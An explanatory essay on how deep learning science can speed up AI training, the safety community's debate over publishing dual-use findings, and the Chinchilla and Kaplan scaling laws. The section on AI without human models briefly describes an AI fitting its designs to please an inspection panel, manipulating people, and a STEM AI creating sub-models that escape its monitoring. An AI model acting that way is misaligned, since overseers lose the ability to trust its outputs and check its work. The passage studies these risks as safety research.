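# Capability gains from deep learning science, and whether a science AI's results could be filtered for safety

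## What deep learning science is and how a finding becomes a capability gain

Deep learning is the method behind nearly all current AI. A program adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, step by step, until the network does some task well. Deep learning science is research that aims to explain or predict how such networks train and how they generalize to cases that were not in their training data. Although the research doesn't aim to produce a better product, people who understand training better can sometimes train more cheaply. This worries some AI safety researchers, who want the understanding because it may help people predict and correct what AI systems do, but would rather not give developers a faster route to powerful systems. One idea is to have the research done by an AI that knows mathematics and science but nothing about people. Somebody would then have to decide what to do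 with its results.

### How a network trains

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The formula is arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer below, combines them and passes a new list to the layer above. The length of the list is the network's width, and the number of layers is its depth.

Training starts from random weights. The program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the right answer and computes the loss, a single number that grows as the answer gets worse. For a language model the example is a stretch of text, and the right answer is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The program then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and it moves each weight a little in the opposite direction:

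new weight = old weight − η × gradient

Here η is the learning rate. A weight of 2.0 with a gradient of 3 and a learning rate of 0.1 becomes 1.7. The program repeats this update many thousands of times. Training is very slow if the learning rate is too small. If it is too large, the steps overshoot and the loss can rise sharply.

The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that somebody chooses before the run. Other hyperparameters include width, depth, the spread of the random starting weights, and the batch size, which is the number of examples the program averages over before each step.

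Compute is the amount of arithmetic in a run. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so training a small research model with 10 million parameters on 400 million tokens of text takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP for notable models of 2023, about half a million times as much. Pretraining is the long first stage of training a language model, in which it learns from a huge mass of general text before developers adapt it to particular uses.

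### What the science studies

Generalization is an old puzzle in deep learning. Many networks have more parameters than training examples, so a network could in principle memorize every example and fail on anything new. This mostly does not happen, and according to the Simons Foundation's *How Do Deep Networks of AI Learn?* (2020), no one was sure why.

Six years later, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that parts of an answer are emerging. They expect a physics-style theory that predicts bulk quantities such as the loss, but not individual weights. They divide a training setup into four parts: the architecture (the formula), the data, the task (the loss to minimize) and the learning rule (the update equation, with its starting weights and hyperparameters). Researchers can inspect all four and record every weight and gradient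 at every step, but the parts interact in ways that nobody can predict by reading them.

One way to study deep learning is to simplify networks until the mathematics is solvable. Deep linear networks, for example, leave out the nonlinear steps that give ordinary networks their power. Theorists can solve the equations for their training exactly, and have found that these networks learn the simple components of a task before the complex ones. Imbue (2026), an AI company where Simon works, reports that the same order recurs in realistic networks.

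Researchers can also simplify the data. A synthetic task is a training problem that a program generates, with no human-written data. For modular addition, the program lists all 9,409 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 96 and labels each pair with the remainder after dividing its sum by 97. A researcher can train a small network on half of these examples and test it on the other half, knowing exactly which rule the network should learn.

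### Three routes to cheaper training

A capability gain is any change that lets a developer reach the same model performance with less compute, or better performance with the same compute. A finding about training leads to a gain only when somebody uses it. Simon and colleagues list several practical benefits of theory so far, three of which can lead to capability gains.

The most direct way a finding becomes a capability gain is by helping a developer allocate a fixed budget better. The developer can train a large network on a little data or a smaller network on more. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, data and compute. The developer fits it on small, inexpensive runs, then picks the split between size and data with the lowest predicted loss, without changing the network's design.

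Theory can also remove trial runs. Suppose a developer wants to try ten learning rates. At full size that means ten full runs. Now suppose there is a rule for rescaling the best setting of a small model so that it suits a large one, which is what researchers call hyperparameter transfer. If the small model costs 1% of the large one, the ten trials cost a tenth of a full run, and the total bill drops from 10 runs to 1.1. (Few developers could ever afford the ten full runs. They would have guessed, so in practice the rule may show up as a better final model and not as a smaller bill.)

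A finding can also lead someone to a new design. For example, a researcher who knows why one optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights) wastes steps may be able to write another that wastes fewer. This is where it is hardest to tell how much credit the finding deserves, because inventors can find a design by trial and error and explain it afterwards. Simon and colleagues cite optimizers with a theoretical motivation, but they also list why the popular optimizers Adam and Muon beat simpler ones among the field's open questions, and they acknowledge that people found today's training methods largely by trial and error.

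### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare such different changes by converting them into compute. A training method here includes everything from architecture to optimizer. For two methods A and B, Gundlach and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain of B over A as f(C), where B with compute C/f(C) matches the performance of A with compute C.

Suppose A needs 1,000 units of compute to reach a certain loss and B needs only 250. The gain is then f(1,000) = 1,000/250 = 4. The developer can save 750 units, or use all 1,000 on B and get a better model than A would produce with the same compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the second choice as a rise in "effective compute", which is the actual compute multiplied by the gain.

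The notation f(C) is there because the gain can depend on the budget. Loss tends to fall as a power of compute, towards a floor that no model can get below. Write the loss above the floor as a·C^(−α) for method A and b·C^(−β) for method B. Setting B's loss at C/f equal to A's loss at C and solving gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If B has the steeper curve, the gain grows without limit. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, for instance, f grows as the square root of C:

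| Compute for A | Compute for B to match it | Gain f(C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 2,500 | 40 |
| 10,000,000 | 25,000 | 400 |

The size of the gain here depends on whether one fixes the compute of the old method or the new one. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) fix the compute of the improved model and define the gain as how many times more compute the old method would need to match it. In the example, B with 1,000 units matches A with 16,000, so the gain at 1,000 units is 16 by their convention and 4 by the convention of Gundlach and colleagues, and both figures are correct. Davidson and colleagues also caution that a gain of 5 on one benchmark need not be equivalent to five times the compute overall, because a narrow trick, such as teaching a model to use a calculator, helps with some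 tasks and not others.

Some changes produce gains that grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues trained small Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and LSTMs, the older design that Transformers displaced, and fitted exponents of 0.093 and 0.067 respectively. With these exponents, the formula makes f grow roughly as C^0.28, so every tenfold rise in compute nearly doubles the gain. Within their experiments, the measured gain rose from about 8 to 29. The gain from other changes does not grow with compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size. It helped the small networks of 2016 and still helps today. The paper contrasts it with multi-query attention, a memory-saving change that helps small models little and large models a lot.

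A gain can even start below 1. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) found that innovations whose benefits depend on scale made small models perform worse, and only matched the baseline as the models grew.

### Spillovers, and gains that were coming anyway

A product team can make a capability gain without understanding why it works, for example by trying twenty variants of a component and keeping the fastest. A spillover is a capability gain that follows from research done for understanding or for safety. Maximal-update parameterization, or muP, is a clear example. Theorists studied infinitely wide networks to learn when a network's internal features change during training and when they stay fixed. This work produced rules for scaling starting weights and learning rates with width, and according to Imbue, developers now use muP to train production-scale language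 models. Safety research can also improve capabilities, and the AI Safety Book's *Safety and General Capabilities* advises researchers to watch for this and to favor work that speeds up safety more than it speeds up everything else.

How much a spillover matters depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose a theorist publishes a rule that halves the cost of training. The gross gain is twofold. If another group would have found the rule six months later, the counterfactual gain is the same twofold saving, but it lasts only six months.

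Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued that as reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, grew more important, it also became more certain that somebody would do it. The essay *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes this argument to reject it, and says the harm from such work is much larger than it looks. Measuring the gross gain could not settle this disagreement, because the two sides could agree that a technique cut costs tenfold and still disagree about whether its inventors sped anything up.

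### An AI without data about people

*Thoughts on Human Models*, by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019), makes the case for keeping knowledge of people out of AI systems. A human model is, roughly, anything in an AI system that represents what people want, approve of or do. Their main worry is that human models make the system's work harder to check. If an AI that designs a city's transit network knows about transit and nothing about people, a design that looks good to a panel of inspectors is decent evidence of a good design. If the AI also knows what people approve of, it may have fitted the design to the panel, so the panel's approval is weaker evidence.

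Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. If a bug flipped a plus sign to a minus, an AI with an abstract goal such as solving puzzles would fail at its task, but the same bug in an AI that pursues human preferences could be far worse. A system with an accurate model of people is also already close to one that manipulates them, and a system that cares about human values gives outsiders something to threaten. Two further concerns are more speculative. A detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer, and a system that predicts goal-directed people might develop goal-directed parts, though Kumar and Garrabrant think this second possibility adds only a little risk.

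They acknowledge that most useful tasks start from something people want, and that such tasks are hard to specify to a system that has no idea what people want. Even an abstract puzzle carries some information about its designer.

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, described a concrete version called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which inspect a network's internals, to check that it thinks about nothing else. The scheme's safety depends on the AI never thinking about people, so it could not help align other AIs with people. Hubinger saw this as a serious drawback, because the technology the AI produced might still make powerful AI easier to build. The scheme also had a loophole, since a model that thinks only about these problems could still create other models that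 do not.

Deep learning science seems to avoid part of that drawback. A science AI, meaning an AI trained on mathematics, code and science but on no data about people, could study how networks train on modular addition. The update equation is mathematics, a program generates the data, and the loss provides the score, so no person has to rate anything. If the AI predicts the best learning rate for a network of a given width, someone can test the prediction by training the network. This is close to the independent check that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted, and they note that an AI trained in a procedurally generated world is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Some of the AI's findings about why a network learns one rule rather than another that fits the same examples might bear directly on safety. Its training data would still carry some information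 about people, since people wrote the code and the science.

But removing data about people does not remove knowledge of how to train AI, which is all this research produces. A rule for setting learning rates, for example, contains nothing about people, but if it holds for language models as well as toy networks, a developer can use it as soon as it is published. A reviewer might also not see how large the gain is. Gundlach and colleagues warn that improvements which depend on scale can look modest in small experiments, so a result with a gain near 1 on a synthetic task might be worth far more to a company with a thousand times the compute. Whoever ran a science AI would therefore need an output filter, a rule for which results to release, in what form and to whom. The filter would have to separate findings that help people predict and correct AI systems from findings that make those systems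 cheaper to build, and the same findings may do both.

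## Four views on whether studying training speeds up AI

Safety researchers have argued for years about what to do with findings that might help both safety and capabilities. They have mostly argued about a neighboring field, mechanistic interpretability, whose researchers study trained networks to learn which internal parts produce which behavior. In April 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two AI safety researchers, asked online whether people in that field should publish their results, and collected opinions from colleagues. One of those colleagues, Stephen Casper, remarked that the worry about advancing capabilities may apply to the science of machine learning in general, not just to interpretability. Deep learning science is arguably more worrying than interpretability because it studies the training process itself.

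Hobbhahn and Chan described three ways in which the research could speed up AI. A researcher might stumble on a change that makes networks better, or publish a finding that gives someone else the idea for one. The research might also produce tools that let developers find a model's faults sooner and so get through more versions. At the time they knew of no attempt to make networks more interpretable that had also made them more capable. They did know of two capability papers whose authors confirmed that an interpretability result had been a core motivation. (Worry about one new architecture, H3, had prompted the discussion.)

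### One tech tree

Lucius Bushnaq, another of the researchers Hobbhahn and Chan asked, thought that aligning a language model properly would take far more understanding than anyone has. Bushnaq's rough standard was being able to write a language model in ordinary code, without any training, that performs about as well as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. Someone who could do that would presumably also see what is wasteful in today's designs. Bushnaq expected the waste to be large, because people found those designs mostly by guesswork and there is little sign that they are near the limit of what the hardware and data allow.

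If this is right, interpretability's small contribution to capabilities so far isn't reassuring, because it may just mean that interpretability isn't very good yet. Hobbhahn and Chan were less worried overall, but they too thought the capability risk of interpretability tools probably grows in proportion to their usefulness for alignment.

A commenter under the post called understanding networks and improving them "all one tech tree", after the charts in strategy games that show which inventions a player needs before others. The commenter compared this to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for bombs and reactors. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* describes research as dual-use in this sense if it yields an important prerequisite for both good and bad later technologies, so a result can be harmless in itself and still count. The commenter thought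 some insights might help alignment a bit more than capabilities, but doubted that anyone could pick them out in advance. Often people would know only years after publication, once the field had worked out all their uses. The commenter also thought that building a powerful system is easier than aiming it, so whoever learned to aim one would probably have learned how to build one too.

None of this shows that publishing does harm on balance, because the net effect of a finding that helps both sides depends on who uses it and how quickly. James Payor, another commenter, argued that improving capabilities seems in practice to be easier than understanding them, and that capability work has far more people, attention and money. He described a pattern in which researchers understand their networks a little better, then somebody uses the insight to design a better architecture or scale things up,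 and everyone ends up with a more complicated network that nobody understands.

People who work on theory for the sake of safety sometimes describe goals that fit this picture. The UK AI Security Institute's *Learning Theory* agenda aims to find the factors that shape learning and turn them into means of control. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk on the theory that the safety group Timaeus studies, Hoogland (2025) suggested that a deep enough understanding could eventually allow precise control over an AI's capabilities. It's hard to see why such control would work only for reducing capabilities.

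### Compute and trial and error

Another commenter started from the same observation as Payor, that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, but drew the opposite conclusion. The commenter thought this imbalance makes publishing very good for interpretability's relative progress. The commenter also doubted that people who aren't trying to get more out of training will do so by accident, since many others are trying and find it hard.

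The history mostly supports this. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that most capability advances had come from high-level ideas combined with trial and error, and that detailed understanding of networks had contributed very little. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory of deep learning, went further in Daniel Filan's 2024 podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, saying that capability progress so far had needed essentially no theory. Clever people had been involved, he said, but he thought deep learning worked because it was in some sense easy, and that the theory behind it was nowhere near as deep as what certain advances in mathematics and physics had required.

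Designs based on an insight also tend to disappoint at scale. AI researchers call this the bitter lesson, after an essay by Richard Sutton, who argued that methods that rely on more compute eventually beat methods with human insight built in. A participant in the discussion of H3 thought the lesson applied to almost every attempt to build extra structure into a neural network. Asked for exceptions other than attention (the mechanism by which a Transformer relates each token to the others), someone listed residual connections, which let signals skip layers, better ways of encoding a token's position, and layer normalization. Current language models rely on all of these. So although most such ideas fail, as the lesson predicts, the few that work can be worth more than it suggests.

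In October 2024, people in another online exchange discussed whether AI companies fund interpretability because it is commercially useful. One commenter knew of no case in which interpretability had made a major contribution to capabilities that would not have happened otherwise, and warned against treating a paper that introduces a technique as evidence that the technique works. The commenter expected interpretability to start helping capabilities as it improved, but was unsure whether it would help more than working on capabilities directly.

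Influence that can't be traced to specific improvements is harder to rule out. Chris Olah's widely read explanations of neural networks, for example, may have changed how a generation of engineers thinks. A commenter in the 2024 exchange compared this to the influence of a good linear algebra textbook. In 2023, two people discussed a bet about his influence. One would have bet at even odds that a survey of good machine learning engineers would put nothing by Olah among the ten most recommended readings. The other thought Olah's influence was large, but would take the opposite side only at 2:1 odds in their own favor.

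There are also counterexamples, if informal analysis counts as understanding. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the field's long study of attention mechanisms with many fundamental improvements. Much of that study was ad hoc and relied on intuition and rough experiments, so a skeptic could call it trial and error. A commenter in another 2023 discussion had doubted that interpretability would advance capabilities, but passed on a worry from a conversation with Oliver Habryka and others. The worry was that each experiment costs more as models grow, so developers may start looking to interpretability for ideas they used to get by tinkering.

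People who think the capability effect is small also think secrecy has large drawbacks. Hobbhahn and Chan wrote that publishing lets more people work on the problem and build on each other's results, helps newcomers get noticed, makes authors take more care, and brings them criticism. A commenter called 1a3orn added that interpretability has to produce usable tools, and that tools improve because thousands of people use them, complain and fix small things. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if it meant that everybody could look inside their models fairly easily and did. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, worried about published results that directly help capabilities, but thought that tracing the indirect effects of fundamental insights was too hard and would paralyze people.

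An academic at the University of Melbourne argued that mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists will publish something, and that it will be capabilities work if nobody recruits them into alignment.

### Judging each finding

Hobbhahn and Chan recommended that researchers decide case by case who should see their work, weighing how easily it advances alignment against how much it could advance capabilities. Work with high capability potential would go first to a few trusted people. Safer work could go to a specialist forum, a public preprint or a conference, where there are more readers and they mostly care about capabilities.

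They also ranked kinds of work by risk. Techniques for detecting something inside a model, such as probing its internal signals for a particular concept, seemed less risky because they rarely have implications for how to build the next model. Finding another example of a familiar mechanism carried very little risk. Foundational insights had the largest potential downside because they can lead to major changes in architecture or training. By this ranking, a good deal of deep learning science belongs in the riskiest group. Publication is irreversible, and Hobbhahn and Chan cautioned that a few findings do most of the good and most of the harm. A researcher who has published five minor results without incident has therefore learned almost nothing about the risk of publishing a major one.

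Researchers could respond by choosing targeted work over exploratory work. If they set out to detect deception in a model, they have a safety use in mind from the start. Studying how networks learn in general could produce any kind of finding, and readers will decide how to use it. Nanda agreed that the choice of project matters more than the decision to publish, and Casper thought that work too risky to publish is often better left undone.

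But some of the safety results researchers most want are exploratory. One example is work on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, making its internals hard to read. Nanda called superposition one of the biggest open problems in interpretability and thought studying it was well worth the capability risk. Hobbhahn and Chan used it as an example of that risk, because a breakthrough might also lead to architectures that need a tenth of the compute that Transformers do.

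Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that how openly interpretability researchers publish should depend on how well their research is going. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Soares supported the field and guessed that it was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. Soares thought it was important for the field to grow and that secrecy would get in the way. But Soares expected that a field successful enough to matter would find serious capability improvements before it solved alignment, and would have to go private before it found them. Soares wanted researchers who discovered something that could significantly advance the frontier to keep it closed, perhaps sharing it with a network of people who had promised not to use it for capabilities. Soares also thought it was much more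 important to stop people from publishing direct capability research than to close interpretability research.

This advice is hard to follow because researchers have to stop sharing their work before they reach the dangerous insight, when their only evidence is a record of harmless ones.

Timaeus has had to apply this kind of judgment to deep learning science. The organization works on singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same behavior. According to the theory, learning trades accuracy against a geometric measure of complexity and can jump from one kind of solution to another as data accumulate.

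When it launched in 2023, Timaeus acknowledged that progress on the theory could contribute to faster capabilities in the medium term. It said it was taking advice from other alignment researchers and would soon set up institutional arrangements to manage the risk. Murfet, who established the research agenda, said in the 2024 interview that the group favored directions that seemed to help alignment enough relative to capabilities. These judgments were rough, and Murfet had no systematic way of making them. Murfet said they might look foolish within six months, because a theory can suddenly yield many insights, whereas experiments yield insight roughly in proportion to the effort.

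Murfet's main consideration was whether capability progress would get stuck. If developers can reach dangerous systems without any deep new insight, a little extra theory makes little difference to when they arrive. If they hit a plateau, a better account of how data shape a network might be exactly what they need to design a better architecture. Filan pointed out that the same question arises for alignment, which gives four cases:

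| | Capabilities need new theory | Capabilities don't need new theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment needs new theory** | Compare how much theory speeds up each | Do the theory |
| **Alignment doesn't need new theory** | Avoid the theory | Compare how much theory speeds up each |

Murfet thought the evidence pointed to the top right. A plateau would be a reason to reconsider, particularly if the AI companies' experimental approach to alignment turned out to work.

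By 2026 Murfet and colleagues were planning for AI progress that might not plateau. In June, as Clark reported in *Import AI 461* (2026), people from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team founded a nonprofit called Sequent, since renamed Resolution. The founders think superintelligence may arrive within a few years. They plan to automate much of their research and to publish openly and fast by default, "subject to dual-use review". They did not say who would do the review or what would fail it.

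In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen, one of the recruits, recalls worrying before joining that Resolution's emphasis on automation might contribute to research that improves capabilities. Gillen's best guess is that Resolution will stick to making good use of existing models, but Gillen did not want the team's decision to join to count as an endorsement of everything else at Resolution. Resolution plans to publish discussions of the subject.

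### Faster training as a goal

Many deep learning theorists want their work to make training cheaper. Simon and colleagues (2026) give practical reasons for developing a theory, including better performance at fixed compute and data budgets, faster convergence and less hyperparameter tuning. They also cite safety. Governments will probably need to regulate AI, which is hard when nobody can describe the technology clearly, and a theory might identify the variables that matter. It could also give mechanistic interpretability firmer foundations, for example by showing when the field's usual assumptions about networks hold.

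Their historical analogies are steam engines and airplanes. Engineers built steam engines before anyone had a science of heat, and the engines helped motivate thermodynamics, which went on to explain far more than engine efficiency. Aerodynamics likewise grew out of early flight and then led to better aircraft. Hoogland also uses the steam engine, but to argue for safety, because people needed a scientific understanding of engines to prevent disasters. Both arguments seem right, and they rest on the same science.

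Simon and colleagues answer five objections to their program, but none of the five is that it might bring powerful AI sooner. Someone with that worry could still welcome the work for a reason that Hobbhahn and Chan considered in 2023. If developers are going to make models more efficient anyway, it may be better that they do so by understanding them than by scale and trial and error, because the resulting models may be easier to understand. Hobbhahn and Chan were not sure the benefit would last, because other developers would probably modify the new designs by trial and error and make them opaque again.

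Simon and colleagues concede that theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning. They expect it to become useful through "local theories" that each cover one part of the process, such as how to scale hyperparameters. They also respond to the objection that AI will understand itself before people do, saying they think progress is more likely to come from people working with AI than from AI alone. They expect that people will need to help oversee AI systems, and think that a theory people can follow would make this easier.

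In *Quick Paper Review* (2026), Chan liked the paper but found its examples of practical use weak. Chan thinks the research has mainly led to more research of the same kind, which explains known phenomena after the fact. The notable exception is hyperparameter scaling, particularly muP, but Chan thinks people could also have derived those rules from experiments or a simple toy model. The engineers Chan has talked to say that academic theories of this kind have not been useful in practice for large language models. This is hard to reconcile with Imbue's report that developers use muP to train production models, unless the engineers meant other theories or work at companies that tune their models in other ways.

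A reader replied that the theory was impressive, and that its failure to connect with frontier models was informative because it suggested that the important complexity lies in the data. Chan was unpersuaded, arguing that much simpler toy models of superposition had led to techniques that at least one frontier company uses in production, so mathematical sophistication evidently did not determine whether a theory applied to frontier models.

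Chan's review is reassuring about acceleration, since a theory that engineers don't use can't have sped up their work much. But it is discouraging about safety for similar reasons. Chan notes that Simon and colleagues do not hope to identify which algorithm a particular network has learned, and that their theory would not be a rigorous tool for auditing a network.

### Where the views part

People disagree here about at least four questions, and they can combine their answers in more ways than the four positions cover.

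They disagree about whether understanding caused the gains. Chan and Imbue can agree that muP works but disagree about how much credit the theory deserves, because Chan thinks people could have found muP's rules without the theory. It is hard even to say what the gain was from influence like Olah's.

They disagree about how large the gains were, or will be. Bushnaq accepts that interpretability has contributed little so far but expects it to contribute a great deal more once it succeeds. A record of small gains is therefore compatible with that position, though it is evidence against the view that the harm is already large. Deep learning science is a better test than interpretability because people have used some of its results at scale.

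The views differ on whether the capability gains would have come anyway. Murfet's defense of singular learning theory depends heavily on the assumption that capabilities will advance without the theory. But if other people were about to make a discovery, publishing it a few months early does little for alignment as well as for capabilities.

They also disagree about whether anyone can separate a finding's safety value from its value to developers. Hobbhahn and Chan's criteria, Soares's advice and Resolution's dual-use review all require somebody to recognize a dangerous result before it gets out. The commenter who wrote about the tech tree thinks people usually can't. Simon and colleagues don't need to settle the question, since they want both safety and cheaper training.

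## Scaling laws and how compute is divided between model size and data

Scaling laws guide large training runs across the AI industry, as Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues note in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026). These laws are probably the clearest case of research on training making it cheaper. It's much less clear that this required anyone to understand why the laws hold.

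### The formula

The best-known scaling law comes from the AI company DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues published it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss at the end of pretraining, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. (In the usual units, a loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%.)

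E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. It is above zero because no model can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having finite data. A and B set the size of these terms, while the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues fitted the five constants to DeepMind's data and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these values, doubling the model's size cuts the size penalty by about 21%, and doubling the data cuts the data penalty by about 22%.

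### The best split

Training compute C is roughly 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, explain the factor of six in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). To make a prediction, the network does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Computing the gradient takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to about six.

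On a fixed budget, then, D = C/(6N), and a larger model sees less text. Putting this into the formula gives

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

As N rises, the size penalty falls and the data penalty grows. The loss is lowest where its slope with respect to N is zero:

−αA·N^(−α−1) + βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and putting D back in place of C/(6N) leaves

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

So at the best split, making the model 1% larger helps exactly as much as adding 1% more data. Solving for N and D gives

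N = G·(C/6)^a and D = (1/G)·(C/6)^b

where a = β/(α+β), b = α/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The exponents a and b add up to 1, and they depend only on the ratio of α to β. If α and β are equal, a and b are both one half, and the developer should increase model size and data at the same rate. With the constants above, a is 0.51. A developer with a budget of 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP should then train a model of about 73 billion parameters on about 1.3 trillion tokens, or roughly 18 tokens per parameter.

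### From data curves to Chinchilla

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu made the first broad measurements in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They took subsets of large datasets, starting at around 0.1% of the data and roughly doubling the size each time, and searched for the best model for each subset. The error fell as a power of the amount of data in translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time.

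Most theory at the time predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1. Hestness and colleagues measured exponents between −0.07 and −0.35 and couldn't explain them. They also found that better architectures lowered the curve without making it steeper, which conflicts with the different exponents that Gundlach and colleagues later measured for LSTMs and Transformers. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) pointed out that this kind of work showed that a power law existed but gave no practical way to predict how a particular model would perform.

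Kaplan and colleagues filled much of that gap for language models. They trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that both should grow as about C^0.5. The two recipes drift apart as budgets grow:

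| Increase in compute | Kaplan: parameters | Kaplan: data | Hoffmann: parameters | Hoffmann: data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 10,000 times | 832 times | 12 times | 100 times | 100 times |

Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several models after it, according to Porian, Wortsman and colleagues in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). By 2022 the largest models had up to 530 billion parameters, but most were trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

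Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their recipe increased data so slowly that, at some compute budget, the loss they predicted would be lower than their own data curve allowed. They put this point at about 10,000 petaflop-days (8.6 × 10²³ FLOP), give or take a factor of ten, and guessed that it might be where Transformers run out of things to learn from text. DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher used 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, so the industry had nearly reached that point within two years.

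Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the exponent a in three ways. Picking the lowest loss at each level of compute from many training curves gave 0.50. Training models of different sizes with the same compute budget and finding the size with the lowest loss gave 0.49. Fitting the formula gave 0.46.

They then tested the recipe by training Chinchilla, which had about the same compute budget as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters:

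| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 74.5% | 77.4% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four. It also needed less compute to produce each token, because it had a quarter as many parameters.

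The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also had a newer optimizer (AdamW instead of Adam), a slightly different tokenizer and higher-precision copies of its weights. In a test on a model with 680 million parameters, the optimizer and precision changes alone clearly improved results. The comparison also includes only two large runs. A smaller experiment provides better evidence on how to split compute between model size and data. When two models were trained with 10²¹ FLOP each and the same batch size and learning rate, the one of the size Hoffmann recommended (2.8 billion parameters) beat the one of the size Kaplan recommended (4.7 billion).

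### Why Kaplan's fit went wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate over a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model, so the losses they recorded partway through were higher than they needed to be. Porian and colleagues tested this by reproducing Kaplan's result and then fixing one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs. Kaplan's raw exponent was 0.88 (the published 0.73 includes a correction for batch size), and the reproduction started close to it:

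| Change, added to those above it | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the final layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and an Adam setting by model size, and drop the schedule | 0.50 |

The final layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their compute count. In the reproduction, leaving it out understated compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. As a result, their fit showed model size growing too steeply with compute.

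Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate climbs from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warmup of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. A small model had to finish the whole warmup before it could learn properly, so it seemed to need more data than it did. Larger models needed that much data anyway. As a result, the best amount of data seemed to grow slowly with compute.

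Batch size caused a similar problem. Kaplan and colleagues used about half a million tokens per step, which left the small models with only a few hundred steps.

Changing the learning-rate schedule, which Hoffmann had blamed for Kaplan's error, moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the last fit matched Hoffmann's result without lowering the learning rate during training. Lowering it still reduces the loss but has little effect on the best split between model size and data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still gives the older kind of explanation, attributing Kaplan's error to extrapolating from the early part of training.

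Pearce and Song reached part of the same answer with algebra in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024). Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into lists of numbers, because the curves looked cleaner without them. Pearce and Song rewrote Hoffmann's formula without embedding parameters and simulated models of the sizes Kaplan had trained. They got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, although the true exponent in the simulation was close to 0.5. Embeddings make up half of a model with about 20 million parameters but a negligible part of a very large one, so leaving them out distorts the curve only for small models. Pearce and Song did not look at warmup, which may be why their exponent was near Kaplan's published 0.73 rather than the raw 0.88.

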